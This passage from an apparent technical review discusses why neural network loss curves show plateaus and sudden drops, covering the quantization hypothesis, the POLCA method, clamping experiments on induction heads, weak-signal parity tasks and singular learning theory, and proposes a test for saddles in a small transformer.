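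Language models fit this picture less well. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, and the tokens did not separate by loss into solved and unsolved groups. They suggest that most predictions depend on several quanta. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small drops can approximate any smooth decline.

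The assumption that quanta are independent is also doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for leaving the dependencies between skills largely unexplored. Minniti and colleagues found such dependencies in tasks where the answer to one could serve as an input to another. The network learned the simpler "parent" tasks first when the two kinds of task were almost equally frequent, but it mostly learned the harder "child" tasks first when they were five times as frequent, apparently by a route that did not use the parents.

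*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time. In this model, the loss follows power laws with the same exponent for training steps as for parameters, whereas the quantization model predicts a slower fall with steps. Published measurements seem closer to the Domino model, though neither model gives realistic exponents for every distribution of skills.

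### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

Finding hidden drops is easy when the tasks are known beforehand. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA for cases where they are not. It splits the change in loss in two ways, by example and by direction in the space of weights. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution of one stretch of training is approximately

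⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ · ⟨b, Δθ⟩,

where Δθ is the change in the weights and the angle brackets denote dot products. A further term corrects for curvature. Adding up the contributions gives each example a separate loss curve for each direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves change at similar times.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied POLCA to a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases where a 1 carries over from the previous digit. Carries made up at most 51% of any of those clusters, but 97% of one POLCA cluster. The ordinary loss was nearly flat after step 1,000, yet 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had a breakthrough after that, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves.

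They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for instance, contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results make hidden drops plausible but are weaker evidence for saddles. The test for a breakthrough finds the moment when a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, so a late breakthrough by this definition is not necessarily steep.

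Kangaslahti and colleagues used the directions in which the loss curves upwards most steeply, but training leaves a saddle along a direction in which it curves downwards. In the two-weight model with target s, the escape direction has curvature −s at zero and +2s at the solution, so it would become one of the directions with the steepest upward curvature only after the drop. POLCA could still find this direction later, because it adds new directions throughout training and follows each one over the whole run. For large models, computing these directions would take a lot of compute, and saving the frequent checkpoints that the method needs would take a lot of storage.

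### Circuits with several parts

An alternative explanation is that if an ability needs a circuit with several parts, none useful alone, the loss stays high until all of them work. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a two-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward blocks. Each training sequence showed labeled images of two handwritten characters, then another image of one of those characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to read them from the context.

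The loss first reached a plateau at log 2. At this point the model had narrowed the five possible labels to the two in the context, but it chose between those two at random and was right half the time. The loss then dropped to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues kept a single induction head and, from the first training step, replaced parts of the circuit with perfect versions while the rest trained as usual. They call this clamping. The table shows how the loss changed.

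| Clamped parts | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Roughly exponential fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

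Clamping also showed why some data lengthened the plateau. Increasing the number of character classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed only copying.

To explain the table, Singh and colleagues used a toy model that learns the product of three vectors, and proved that its plateau comes from a saddle. Clamping one vector shortened the plateau, and clamping two left a smooth exponential fall in the loss. Products of three, two and one small weights behave the same way, so in this model the circuit account and the saddle account describe the same event.

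For two equal weights with a target product of 1, the loss falls faster and faster before it slows down whenever the product starts below one third. For three equal weights, the limit is two fifths. An S-shaped loss curve therefore does not require tiny initial weights, and a mild one is weak evidence of how close training started to a saddle. A plateau much longer than the drop does require parts that contribute very little at the start. These parts may still be large matrices, because only their useful component has to be small. In that case, clamping is a better test than changing the initial scale.

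In the full model, all the second-layer heads showed some induction-like attention, and several became strong. This does not match the theory for linear attention, in which a single head grows while the others stay near zero. One head in the full model emerged first and was the strongest, but removing it after training lowered accuracy by only about 1%. Each head could also learn the task alone, though later than the full set did.

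### Weak signals

Parity tasks suggest that some plateaus come from the data rather than the initial weights. Rawal and DeWeese's depth law excludes these tasks because no single bit is correlated with the answer. When the answer is the parity of three bits out of 100, no pair of bits is correlated with it either, and there are 161,700 possible triples. The network has to build on the tiny correlations that its randomly initialized neurons happen to have with the parity of the right triple.

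A weak signal and a saddle can act together, because a weak signal slows the growth of the weights near the saddle. But a weak signal can also cause a plateau without any saddle. Minniti and colleagues estimate the time to learn a quantum as

T ≈ d / (ηps),

where d is the progress it needs, η is the learning rate, p is the share of examples that use it, and s is the average gradient towards it on those examples. This formula treats s as constant, so progress is steady. Near a saddle, the gradient grows with the progress already made, so progress accelerates.

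Both accounts predict a wait inversely proportional to p, so the finding that frequent tasks drop earlier supports them equally. Measuring the weights during the plateau could distinguish them. Under gradient descent, the useful part of the weights should grow exponentially near a saddle with two small factors, but linearly under a steady weak signal.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory describes the shape of the loss around a solution rather than the path that training takes. Its main quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how fast the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within r of the solution's shrinks as r decreases. For the loss a² + b², the area with loss below r is proportional to r, so λ is 1. For a² alone, with b free, the area is proportional to √r, so λ is ½. A smaller λ means more combinations of weights work about equally well.

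In the theory's Bayesian form, the preferred solution after n examples roughly minimises nL + λ ln n, where L is its average loss. If a simple solution has L = 0.5 and λ = 1, and a better one has L = 0.4 and λ = 10, the better one is preferred only after about 570 examples, so a gradual increase in data can cause a sudden change of solution. The initial weights do not appear in this formula, but in the saddle account they help determine how long the plateau lasts. Running the same training with several initial scales is therefore a good way to tell the two accounts apart.

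According to Barez and colleagues, estimates of λ in transformers change at about the same time as known stages of development. Another study estimated λ for individual attention heads in a two-layer model. Heads with the same function followed similar curves, and the researchers found a previously undescribed circuit for common sequences of tokens. But in nearly all this work, researchers found the changes after training and matched them to events they already knew about. They have not yet used λ to predict a drop.

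The two approaches can still describe the same training run. The saddle account concerns the delay before training leaves one solution for another, and λ describes how complex each solution is. An increase in λ during a drop would be compatible with an escape from a saddle but would not prove one. λ is also defined at a local minimum, so an estimate taken near a saddle is harder to interpret.

### Looking for a saddle in a language model

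Barez and colleagues conclude that the link between specialised attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics is "not yet fully established in realistic transformers". Early Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints produce repetitive output, and small transformers trained on WikiText and TinyStories follow the predicted order of events. Different seeds of Pythia learn to copy at different times. None of these observations shows that a saddle slowed a language model's training before it formed induction heads.

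The formula for induction heads makes a direct test practical. A two-layer model with 50 million parameters, trained on batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, should begin to form them after about 2,800 steps. One could save frequent checkpoints before that point and check whether the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. One could then move the weights slightly in each direction along its eigenvector and resume training. If the model is at a saddle, one of these two moves should make the loss drop much earlier than a random move of the same size would.

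Repeating the run with smaller initial query and key weights would test whether those weights cause the delay. The weights need to be smaller in both layers, because the induction circuit uses attention in each. Adam can hide the effect of the initial scale, so an unchanged delay would not rule out a saddle. A clearly longer delay would be good evidence that these weights start close enough to zero to slow the original run.
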